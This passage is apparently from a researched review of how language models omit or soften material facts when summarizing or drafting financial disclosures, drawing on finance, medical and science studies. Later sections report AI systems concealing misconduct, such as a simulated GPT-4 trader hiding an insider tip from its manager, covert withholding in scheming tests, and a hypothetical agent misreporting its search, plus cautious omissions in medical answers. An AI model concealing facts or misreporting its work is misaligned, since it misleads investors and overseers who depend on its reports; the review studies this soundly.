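A flip does not necessarily mean that the decision got worse. Lee and colleagues use the decision from the full source as the benchmark, but the investor model may read a long document badly. *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary paper from August 2026, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two investor models that Lee and colleagues used. A risk disclosure affected its recommendation about 75% less in a document of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) than in one of 2,000. Lee and colleagues used sources shorter than the longer document, probably around 6,000 words on average, so the drop may have been smaller in their experiment. Even so, some flips could have happened because the summary drew attention to a fact that the model had neglected in the full text.

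A flip also does not show that the missing fact was material in the legal sense. In *TSC v. Northway*, the Supreme Court did not require proof that an omitted fact would have changed a shareholder's vote, so a summary could leave out a material fact without causing a flip. Many small omissions could also combine to cause a flip, even if none was material alone. The 31.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often AI summaries would break securities law.

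The investors in the experiment were also models, and they had to decide from the text they received. A human analyst who sees a surprising bullet point can also open the filing or call the company. The researchers name this as a limitation and call for tests against human judgment.

The summaries were extremely short, but so are some real ones. A seven-page European summary of a 200-page prospectus is compressed about as much. The results are less informative about a model that trims a section by a third. The companies were also all very large. Smaller companies may file shorter reports, which would leave more room for caveats in a summary, but they also have fewer analysts who might notice a missing caveat.

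Several of the paper's authors work for firms with a commercial interest in the subject, including LG AI Research, BlackRock, J.P. Morgan and LinqAlpha, which sells AI research tools to investors. The paper also reports a trial in an unnamed commercial stock-forecasting product. The correlation between the product's ranking of stocks and their actual ranking by return in the next quarter was 8.3% higher with audited summaries than with the original disclosures, and 23.8% higher than with ordinary summaries.

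The paper gives these percentages without the correlations themselves, so the improvements may be less impressive than they sound. A rise from 0.048 to 0.052, for example, would be an improvement of 8.3%. The trial also covered disclosures from only about 100 companies over three quarters, and such correlations vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The flip rates are much stronger evidence, since they come from hundreds of documents and the paper prints the prompts.

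### When every model misses the same fact

The audit compares two summaries and investigates where they differ, so it may miss a caveat that both models drop. A later experiment suggests that this weakness is serious. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search 15,600 annual reports for the thresholds in debt covenants, which are conditions a borrower must meet, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings.

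Gun then had other models read 220 sampled reports in full, all of them reports in which the four original models had found no threshold. Sixteen of the reports did state one, and Gun estimates the overall miss rate at about one in twenty. All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as which parts of the report they read or which clauses the prompt asked for. A company that gives several models the same incomplete folder would have the same problem, and the models' agreement could make its reviewers overconfident.

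This experiment measured omission directly, though in lists of extracted facts rather than summaries. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) measured it only partly. Gun had four models search the same collection of reports for economic shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis or COVID-19. To estimate how much each model missed, Gun took 70 mentions of specific events that an AI judge had accepted as valid and checked how often each model found an event that another model had found. The rates ranged from 48% to 87%.

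By contrast, a separate model searched 40 risk factor sections in which all four models had found no shock, and it found none either. But it read only the risk factors, so it couldn't have found a shock that the company described elsewhere in the report. In the covenant experiment, the checking models read the whole filing, which is probably why they found so much more. AI judges made all these assessments, and no human readers confirmed them.

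Ordinary software caused some of the gaps. For Skyworks Solutions, a chipmaker, 4 of 32 quotations about risks failed an automatic check against the source, so the program discarded the model's entire response, including valid answers about shocks. Anyone who read the blank result as "no shocks reported" would have been wrong.

### Facts that models find but don't use

A fact can stay in the text and still have no influence on the reader. *Reading Is Not Using* tested this with 12 US companies. For each company, the researchers wrote a risk disclosure, such as a legal settlement or a covenant the company was close to breaching. They put the disclosure in a short version of the company's annual report and asked a model whether to buy or sell. They then replaced the disclosure with each of five neutral passages of the same length and averaged the model's answers. The disclosure's influence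 is the difference between the model's answer with the disclosure and this average.

Next they added text that had nothing to do with the company. Since the company's own information stayed the same, a rational reader would have had no reason to change its judgment. In a separate request, they asked the model directly about the risk. These are the results for their main model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 9 billion parameters:

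| Length of the document, in tokens | Rise in the probability of "sell" | Companies for which the model could state the fact when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 points | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 points | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 points | 12 of 12 |

In the two longest documents, the disclosure had no more influence than an irrelevant paragraph. Larger models remained more sensitive to it. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the disclosure raised the probability of selling by 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens and by 3.4 points at 128,000. Removing real disclosures from 20 complete annual reports made no measurable difference to the larger model's judgment, even though it could state the relevant facts in all 20 cases when asked.

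Most of this experiment measured influence, but one part measured omission. The researchers split each document into chunks, had the model take notes on them, and asked for a judgment based on the notes. The disclosure lost its influence at every document length because the notes left it out. This happened even in documents of 2,000 tokens, or about three pages, so length alone can't explain the omission. The notes were generic, and the model had to choose what to keep before it was given the investment question.

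Having the model restate the facts about the risk just before deciding, with the full document still available, worked much better. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the disclosure's influence to 8.5 points. That is more than twice its influence in the short document, so the model may have overreacted, but the experiment has no correct answer to compare it with. Someone also has to know which risk to ask about, so a reviewer who has no idea that a large customer is leaving can't ask for the relevant facts.

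Benchmarks that test models with questions have the same limitation. They don't measure omission, because a model may answer correctly when asked about a fact and still leave it out of a summary. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one such benchmark, tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about SEC filings. Compared with questions about a single passage, accuracy was 18.60% lower on questions that required following one company over several years and 14.35% lower on comparisons between companies. The drop over several years is a warning for anyone using AI to detect changes in a company's disclosures.

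Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, asked people to rate the completeness of five models' answers to questions about the business sections of 21 annual reports from seven large technology companies. The raters agreed with each other only modestly, which is not surprising, since nobody had listed the facts that a complete answer needed. Without such a list, the scores show only how complete the answers seemed to the raters.

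### Earlier studies and the case for shorter text

A shorter disclosure could serve readers better, as long as it keeps the important fact. In *Reading Is Not Using*, unrelated text weakened the influence of an important fact. Long disclosures also make more work for companies. The SEC's chief economist, Joshua White, points out in a Bloomberg Government article that companies have to verify everything they disclose and stand behind it.

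*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment in which human investors received an AI summary of a company's annual report during a conference call. Companies with summaries got 46% more investor questions than companies without them, and more of the questions came from less experienced investors. The questions also followed the topics in the summaries more closely. The experiment did not measure omission, but this result suggests that investors may be less likely to ask about something the summary leaves out.

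Two older studies are now mainly of historical interest. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, had models from 2023 summarize management's discussions from 1,000 annual reports. Of the sentences that GPT-4 copied almost word for word, more than 60% came from the first fifth of the report and less than 10% from the middle.

This could have been sensible, since management's discussion often opens with an overview, so the researchers shuffled the paragraphs to check. Claude 2 then drew evenly on the whole shuffled text but still tended to pick material from the original opening, wherever it now appeared, as if it were selecting by importance. GPT-4 still favored whatever came first. GPT-4 was therefore presumably more likely to omit an important fact from the middle of a report, but Cao and colleagues couldn't count omissions because they had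 no list of facts that belonged in each summary. They measured which parts of the text the models used and how accurately the models reported numbers. The models made up or misused figures about 5% of the time.

*Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) made the best-known argument for shorter text. It reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures were much shorter than the originals and explained the stock market's reaction better. It called the excess text "bloat" and linked it to less efficient prices. Positive documents also became more positive when summarized, and negative ones more negative. The paper interpreted this as a clearer signal, but a summary that drops caveats and offsetting facts would show the same pattern.

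The paper was withdrawn on October 9, 2025, after a co-author's attempt to replicate key results did not support the reported findings. It should no longer count as evidence that shorter disclosures are more informative. The idea may still be right, and the forecasting trial by Lee and colleagues gives it some support. In that trial, audited summaries did better than the full disclosures, but ordinary summaries did worse, by about 12% according to the trial's figures. Both kinds of summary cut more than 90% of the text, so the choice of facts mattered more than the length.

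### Drafting by the issuer remains untested

Nearly all of these experiments started from a finished filing, in which lawyers and executives had already decided what to include. None gave a model a company's internal records and asked it to draft a disclosure. The experiments show that models omit caveats when they shorten a filing, but they don't measure how often a model would miss Norvane's letter in a folder of emails, contracts and board minutes.

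The prompts were also neutral. Lee and colleagues asked for the most material facts, and none of the experiments asked for a calmer draft, though such a request could easily lead the model to omit more caveats. But a company drafting management's discussion has no 20-bullet limit, so there would be less pressure to cut caveats for space.

The closest evidence on drafting still comes from studies that looked for AI text in real disclosures. *More Than Human* tries to establish cause with instrumental variables, a method that looks for outside influences on how much AI a company uses, and concludes that AI text itself makes earnings calls more informative. Esade reports that risk factors with more AI text attracted more trading by individual investors, without clearly making prices less efficient.

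## Experiments in other fields: what models leave out, and why

Medicine has some of the best evidence on omission because doctors can often agree on what a complete answer should contain. Science writing is also useful because researchers can compare a summary's conclusion with the original paper's. A model that omits the limitations of a drug trial may also omit a company's caveats, but medical and scientific texts differ enough from company disclosures that the relevance of each result has to be judged separately.

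### Lost limits in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts, most of which were abstracts from leading science and medical journals. The researchers looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: replacing a specific or quantified group with a whole category, changing a finding from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

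One abstract reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with a severe leg disease and no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for those patients. The summary keeps the topic, the patients and the positive finding, but presents what happened in one study as a general fact about the treatment.

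The researchers also tested whether asking for accuracy helped. For 100 medical abstracts, they counted how many more of the summaries than of the originals contained a broad conclusion:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 more | 60 more |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 more | 73 more |
| DeepSeek | 26 more | 67 more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 more | 4 more |

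Across all the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they have not tested this. Another possible explanation is that the request didn't mention scope, and a model prompted to avoid errors can still replace "was safe in this trial" with the broader claim "is safe". Lee and colleagues got better results with financial filings when their prompt named the caveats and comparisons to keep.

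The study also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the AI summaries. The percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion differed by a smaller factor, because odds rise faster than percentages when an outcome is common. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

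The method counts grammatical changes, and some are harmless. Whether a broad sentence misleads depends on the reader, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and models interpret such sentences differently. The models in the study date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. But the same type of error seems likely to occur with filings, which contain many limits on scope. If "96% of customers other than Norvane renewed last year" becomes "96% of customers renew", the summary omits the exception that investors most need to know about.

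In 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission ran an early comparison of this kind, in which Meta's Llama 2 and the commission's own staff summarized the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors scored the staff's summaries at 81% and the model's at 47%, and found that the model's summaries often lacked emphasis, nuance and context. The trial is now only of historical interest because it used just five documents and a model from 2023.

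### Medical advice with the important step missing

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The researchers listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 across all cases. Three doctors rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could follow from taking a wrong one or omitting a right one. The models wrote their advice as free text, and an automatic grader matched it to the listed actions.

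In the study's later version, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, depending on the AI system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Reiter cites the first version, in which omissions made up 76% of severe errors.

These shares depend partly on the list, because the more necessary actions it contains, the more a short answer will omit. A doctor who did nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of the cases, always through omission. The grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing when the advice only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. The finding that models miss necessary actions more often than they recommend wrong ones is still credible, because it held for nearly all the systems.

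This experiment resembles drafting a disclosure more than most summary studies do. The doctor's request does not name the missing test, so the model has to include it without being told that it belongs in the answer. Similarly, nothing in Norvane's letter indicates that it falls under Item 303. The percentages don't apply to disclosures, because many clinical decisions have established guidelines, while the importance of losing a customer depends on the company.

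Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial with 101 doctors. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them. Plans that included all of these recommendations would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and the model's. So even if a model finds Norvane's letter, the person who reads its output can still omit the fact.

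### Counting omissions and hallucinations separately

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest direct comparison of hallucinations and omissions in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested 18 ways of having a model turn a consultation into a clinical note, and clinicians checked the results sentence by sentence. Asgari and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.

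The gap between omissions and hallucinations is larger than it looks, because the rates have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts. The clinicians found 191 hallucinations and 1,712 omissions. Although they considered only about 17% of the omissions major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations, there were still 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

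Other clinical studies find a smaller gap between omissions and hallucinations. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), which concerns strokes, single models had an omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6%. Having several AI agents work together reduced these to 24.5% and 20.6%. These rates are far higher than those Asgari and colleagues found, but recommending a treatment is a different task from writing up a conversation, so the difference is weak evidence about which system is better.

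*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI note-takers most often omitted patients' social circumstances, reported symptoms and normal findings. Normal findings can matter in a company's records too. For example, "No replacement customer found" is the result of a search, but a model might treat it as nothing to report.

Most omissions probably do little damage. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found omissions and hallucinations in summaries of 100 hospital visits, but the average error had a low potential for harm. A raw count of omissions in filings would therefore be as misleading as a 5% rule of thumb, because someone has to decide which missing facts matter.

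### Length and position

The most obvious cause of omission is lack of space. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) used length limits to find out which facts models prioritize. They had 13 models summarize the same texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model drops the least important facts first. They also compiled questions that summaries of each kind of text usually answer, split the answers into single claims, and measured the share of those claims that each summary supported.

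For abstracts of clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries usually conveyed what the trial was about. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries supported 81% of the claims, and a Llama 3.1 model's supported 71%. The abstracts averaged 290 words, so the models lost roughly 20% to 30% of this information while cutting the text by about a third.

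Length is clearly one cause of omissions, but it isn't the only one, because the two models' summaries were about equally long and GPT-4o's included more. The style of the source can matter too. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' accounts of their illness in clinical language. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts from plainly worded accounts, but only 84% and 81% from accounts in two more distinctive voices.

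The accounts in those voices were longer, so the models had more to cut. The losses also affected the models' diagnoses. Accuracy was 2 points lower for the distinctive voices, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the lost facts. Norvane's letter is also in the customer's own words, while the annual report is in accounting language. A fact that needs translating like this may be easier to lose, although nobody has tested this with company records.

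The evidence that a fact's position affects whether a model omits it is weaker outside finance. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, split news interviews and product reviews into three equal parts and used software to measure how closely each LLM-written summary resembled each part. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the beginning noticeably more than the middle.

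That is a small effect, and some of it may be good editing, since many people put their main point first. The sources were at most 4,000 tokens long, so the experiment can't show what happens deep in an annual report. The shuffling test by Cao and colleagues is better evidence on filings. As one remedy, Alessa and colleagues tried summarizing the beginning, middle and end separately and giving each the same amount of space, but in an annual report this would guarantee space for boilerplate.

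### A different sense of importance

When there isn't room for every fact, a model's priorities determine what it leaves out. Trienes and colleagues found that each model's priorities were very stable from one run to the next. Models from different companies also tended to choose similar facts. Agreement was not consistently higher between models from the same company, so buying a second model from another vendor may not provide an independent opinion. In Gun's covenant experiment, four models likewise missed the same thresholds.

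Eighteen experts then rated how important each question was. The models' priorities correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings, at an average of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Summaries made of randomly chosen sentences scored 0.22.

The experts also disagreed with each other. The correlation between them was 0.60 for meeting transcripts but only 0.16 for discussions of astrophysics, so no model could have matched all of them. They rated types of information in general rather than choosing facts for an actual summary. A low correlation between a model and the experts is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgment than it seems, especially in fields without agreed conventions.

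Still, in one worrying example, all three doctors gave 5 out of 5 for importance to the question of which statistically significant results a trial reported. Models rated it 4.0 when asked, but how often their summaries answered it implied a rating of 2.5. Across all the data, the correlation between what models rated as important and what they put in their summaries was only 0.33.

This probably applies to filings too, at least as a warning about how to check a drafting tool. The company would have to give the model documents that contain a fact like the loss of Norvane and read what it writes, because asking it whether that loss is material is not enough.

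### Changes of tone and certainty

A summary can also mislead by changing the tone of what it keeps. Alessa and colleagues had another model classify each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases. Changes between positive and negative were rare. In the news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, in 9% to 13% of summaries, while about 8% went from neutral to negative. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

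The models seem to tone down strong opinions more than they favor good news. For a company in trouble, that would have much the same effect as softening bad news. But the study used small, older models, and one of them, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, changed the tone of 34.5% of the reviews, more than twice the rate of the others. The study also didn't distinguish between summaries that dropped a fact and summaries that only reworded it.

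Changes in certainty have been easier to isolate. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models single sentences to paraphrase, a task that doesn't require cutting anything. The models still changed how certain the sentence sounded in 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings and 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports. Most models made claims sound more certain more often than they made them sound less certain, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. Another model scored the changes and agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average rater did. But the raters often disagreed with each other, so many readers wouldn't notice some of these changes.

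On average, the models did the opposite of softening, but the results differed between sources. Four of the five models weakened highly certain scientific sentences 20% to 50% of the time. In radiology reports, models generally weakened fewer than 16% of the most certain sentences. "Norvane will not renew" is also a highly certain sentence, so the average is less reassuring for Norvane than it first seems.

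The direction may depend on the kind of text. The researchers suggest that models learn the conventions of a genre, such as the confident style of science journalism or the careful hedging of radiology. If so, a model might soften known facts when it drafts risk factors. Belem and colleagues did not test financial text, so this is a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test.

People's own writing may be changing too. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging fell by 22.8% in abstracts of machine learning papers after language models came into use, while assertive language stayed about the same. AI editing could explain this, although a field's style can also change for other reasons.

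The obvious remedies had mixed results. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt: keep the meaning, don't invent anything and keep the level of certainty. The share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The last instruction mainly balanced the errors, so that models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. That improves the average, but an error in one company's report isn't offset by an opposite error elsewhere.

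Reducing a model's randomness is another common suggestion. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, whereas Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common. The studies used different models and measured different errors, so a company would have to test the setting on its own texts.

### Loss over repeated edits

A filing goes through many drafts, and small changes can add up. In the experiment by Belem and colleagues, each model also paraphrased its own output up to five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the originals after one round, and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round, so repeated paraphrasing doesn't always make the problem much worse.

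*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on longer chains of edits to documents from 52 fields, including accounting. The study used edits that can be undone, so that no one had to write a correct answer for each one. For example, a model splits an organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original exactly. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, software compared the result with the original.

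| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

Models did best on Python code and worse on ordinary prose and specialized documents. The researchers name earnings statements as one of the weaker fields.

For the Claude models, missing items explained only 22% to 27% of this damage, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong. At that rate, deletion would account for six or seven of the 27 points Opus lost overall. For weaker models such as GPT-4o, deletion explained at least 70%. The method probably undercounts deletions, because it compares the number of items before and after. If a model drops one ledger entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the method classifies the error as corruption.

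The loss was also uneven. A model would often get through several edits almost perfectly and then lose 10 points or more in one. Such failures caused about 80% or more of the total damage. Even among the three strongest models, between 38% and 55% of runs had at least one such failure. The earlier calculation for Norvane's letter instead assumed that each step keeps a fact 95% of the time. When losses are uneven, a company might see nine clean drafts and wrongly conclude that the tenth needs no checking.

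Models scored lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Irrelevant files in the folder also lowered the scores, and a basic set of tools for reading and editing files did not help.

I would expect the general pattern to carry over to filings.

 

Large reorganizations, such as splitting and merging documents, caused more damage than local changes, and assembling a prospectus from several reports involves a lot of splitting and merging. But the scores don't apply to real drafting, where people don't undo every edit and lawyers read the versions in between. The models also improved quickly, with OpenAI's best score rising from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so newer ones may lose less.

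### Omissions that follow from training

A model may also leave something out because its developer trained it to be careful. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in medical answers on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 across ten scenarios labeled "Golden Hour", a term for the period when urgent treatment matters most. It averaged 1.8, and once reached 4, across nine labeled "Harm Reduction", which usually means making risky behavior less dangerous.

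Llama 4 did about equally badly on both groups, scoring 2.3 and 2.2, which suggests a general lack of ability. GPT-5.2 could evidently give complete answers but gave fewer of them on the more sensitive topic. That topic might simply be harder, although Claude Opus averaged well under 1 on both. Many of the scores come from a single answer, so the averages are rough.

Filings also cover sensitive topics, such as bribery investigations, deaths at a factory or accusations against an executive. These are often material, but a cautious model might describe them vaguely or skip them. A test that used only lost customers and falling revenue would miss this.

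### When the drafter wants a better story

The requests in these experiments were mostly neutral, but an issuer's may not be. Even a harmless request about style can affect the facts. When Belem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write up a scientific finding in the style of *The New York Times*, it changed how certain the finding sounded in 74.8% of cases, compared with 48.1% for a plain paraphrase, though nobody had asked it to make the finding sound more certain. Human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases, but the journalists may have had more information than the models did.

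An early experiment, *AI-LieDar* (Su et al., 2024), gave models a stronger motive by putting them in simulated conversations where telling the truth conflicted with their assigned goal, such as selling a product with a known flaw. Every model was truthful less than half the time. The researchers counted concealment and evasive answers as partial lies, separate from outright falsehoods. Instructing the models to be truthful helped, but some still misled the other party.

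The sales conversation is closer to an executive's request for a calmer draft than any of the summary experiments are. The main difference is that in a sales conversation the model is under pressure to answer a customer's questions, while nobody questions a draft until someone reviews it. A model might therefore omit facts more easily when drafting.

Some later tests of honesty don't measure omission. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) first asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. Many leading models of the time lied under pressure, including some that did well on tests of factual accuracy. But the benchmark counts an evasive answer as honest, because the model hasn't stated anything it believes is false. So a model could get a perfect score and still leave Norvane out of every draft.

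Pressure can also come from training. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou used the preferences of simulated customers to train small models to write sales pitches. Sales rose by 6.3%, and misleading claims about the products rose by 14%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A company that trained a drafting tool to write drafts its executives would accept could produce a similar effect without asking for omissions. The experiment measured misrepresentation in general, so the size of the effect for omissions is unknown.

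In all of these cases, someone other than the model supplied the motive for leaving facts out. A better memory or a longer summary would not prevent the omissions, because the model is doing roughly what it was prompted or trained to do. The company would have to limit what drafters can ask the model for, or have someone who didn't make the request compare the draft with the facts.

### When the model conceals on its own

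A model can also hide information without being asked to. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known early example, a simulated stock trader. GPT-4 managed a portfolio for a struggling firm whose managers wanted better results, and a colleague tipped it off about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often traded on the tip anyway. In its report to the manager, it consistently left out the tip and attributed the trade to other reasons, such as market trends.

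The report could be a half-truth in the legal sense, accurate about the market but missing the real reason. But the model was hiding its own misconduct, while a drafting model usually has none to hide and gains nothing from keeping Norvane's letter secret. The researchers also built the scenario to provoke this behavior, so it doesn't show how often models conceal things in ordinary office work.

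In a larger follow-up, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked across more situations for "covert actions", such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of tests. Training it to reason about rules against these actions reduced the rate to 0.4%.

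The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The trained model more often recognized that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. An evaluation for filings would face the same problem if its documents looked artificial, for example if a folder contained three routine memos and one letter about the loss of a very large customer.

The risk for filings is greatest when a model both does the work and reports on it. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to search every customer contract for termination notices. The agent can't open 30 of the files, searches the rest and reports that it found no notices. The report is true, but it leaves out the 30 unopened files, and the agent now has its own failure to hide. A program that records which files the agent opened would show which ones it missed, without anyone having to judge the agent's motives.

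### Telling the causes apart

A missing sentence looks the same whatever caused it. Comparing drafts and records can narrow down the cause, as in the case of Norvane's notice:

| Cause | What the drafts and records would show | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | The notice is missing from some drafts even when the request is neutral | Better retrieval, prompts that name the caveats to keep, and a check against company records after each edit |
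| Obedience to a drafter | The notice appears in neutral drafts but disappears when someone asks for a calmer tone | Limits on such requests, a log of them, and a reviewer who did not make them |
| Concealment by the model | The model found the notice, nobody asked it to play the news down, and its report leaves out or denies the finding | Records of what the model did, independent checks of its reports, and changes to its training |

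One draft is rarely enough for this comparison, because a model's output varies from run to run. If the notice appears in 18 of 20 neutral drafts and only 6 of 20 calm ones, the request probably caused most of the omissions in the calm drafts. Concealment is harder to establish. A model that opened the letter but didn't mention it may have misjudged its importance, as the doctors' ratings of clinical trials suggest models can do. Only a false or evasive answer to a direct question would clearly indicate concealment.

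## Measurement studies: ways to detect a missing fact

An omission leaves no sentence to check, so someone must first decide what the draft should contain. Reiter notes that this is easy for a translation if everything in the original belongs in it. But an annual report rightly leaves out most of what the company knows. Detection methods differ mainly in who decides what the draft must include.

### Weighted facts and fixed lists

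The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, uses several people's summaries of the same source to identify which facts matter. Annotators split these summaries into content units, each a single fact regardless of wording, and weight each unit by the number of people who included it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with that number of units.

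Suppose four people summarize the Norvane source. All four include the revenue growth and the notice, three include the 41% share, and one mentions that the company has no replacement. Draft B contains the growth and the share, which weigh 4 + 3 = 7. The best possible pair weighs 8, so draft B scores 0.88 even though it omits the notice. The score is high because a draft with fewer units is compared with a smaller maximum. A later variant sets the maximum using the average number of units in the human summaries instead. That average is three units here, which can weigh at most 11, so draft B's score falls to 0.64.

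The weights are a sensible way to handle disagreement between experts, but they favor consensus. If only one of four lawyers notices a problem with a loan covenant, that problem gets the lowest weight, although the lawyer may be right. The method also takes a lot of work, since several people have to summarize every source.

A single list of key facts takes less work, and some measures use only a target number of facts. One formula divides the number of supported facts in a text by the target and caps the result at 100%. If the target is four, a draft with four true statements about the company's offices scores 100%. The formula also doesn't identify the missing facts, an objection Dejl, Barry and colleagues raise in the paper that tests the next three methods.

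### Three automatic measures of completeness

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, used language models both to list the relevant facts and to check an answer against the list. Each of their three measures takes a user's question, an answer and a set of background texts. The answer's score is the proportion of relevant background facts it covers.

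The most detailed measure splits every text into single statements and discards background statements that a model rates as irrelevant to the question. A model then judges which statements entail others, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true. A background statement counts as covered if a statement in the answer entails it. This takes many comparisons, about 176,000 by the paper's formula for a draft with 20 statements and a source with 400. The model also sees each pair of statements without context, which leads to mistakes.

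Another method turns the texts into questions, answers each question once from the background texts and once from the response being tested, and compares the results. For the software company, one question might be "Will Norvane renew its contract?" The answer in the company's records is no, and draft B contains no answer. This method requires fewer comparisons because it only compares answers to the same question.

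The simplest measure puts everything into one prompt and asks a model to list the covered and missing facts.

To test the measures, the researchers used two datasets in which the background texts contradict each other. An answer that gives only one side is therefore incomplete. They ran each measure with five models and also checked 50 results from one dataset by hand:

| Measure | Best average agreement with the datasets' labels | Fully correct results in the manual check |
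|---|---|---|
| Entailment between statements | Below the other two | 48% |
| Questions and answers | 0.81 | 66% |
| One prompt | 0.85 | 88% |

The single prompt's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. On the dataset with longer texts, the question-and-answer method did better with three of the five models, and the single prompt sometimes failed to match a fact with a paraphrase of it. The single prompt's results also varied more with the choice of model. Filings are long and paraphrase their sources heavily, so I would not assume that the single prompt, though the simplest measure, would also work best on them.

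Scores from different measures are not comparable either. One model's answers to questions from Reddit scored 0.71 under the question-and-answer method and 0.83 under the single-prompt method. A vendor's claim that its drafts are 83% complete means little unless the vendor says how it measured completeness.

All three measures also assume that the background texts contain every key fact, so none could detect the omission of a letter that never left the sales department.

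### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find missing text, without requiring them to judge its importance. Each model received an original poem, number sequence or set of code changes, along with a copy that had about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of the lines it listed that were in fact missing.

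The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code changes. When the task was to find foreign lines inserted into poems instead of lines deleted from them, all three models tested scored close to 99.5%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single missing sentence in a long report would be hard to detect.

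Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss gaps because of the attention mechanism, which relates parts of the input to each other and has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Placeholders don't help in practice, though, because whoever adds them must already know where the gaps are.

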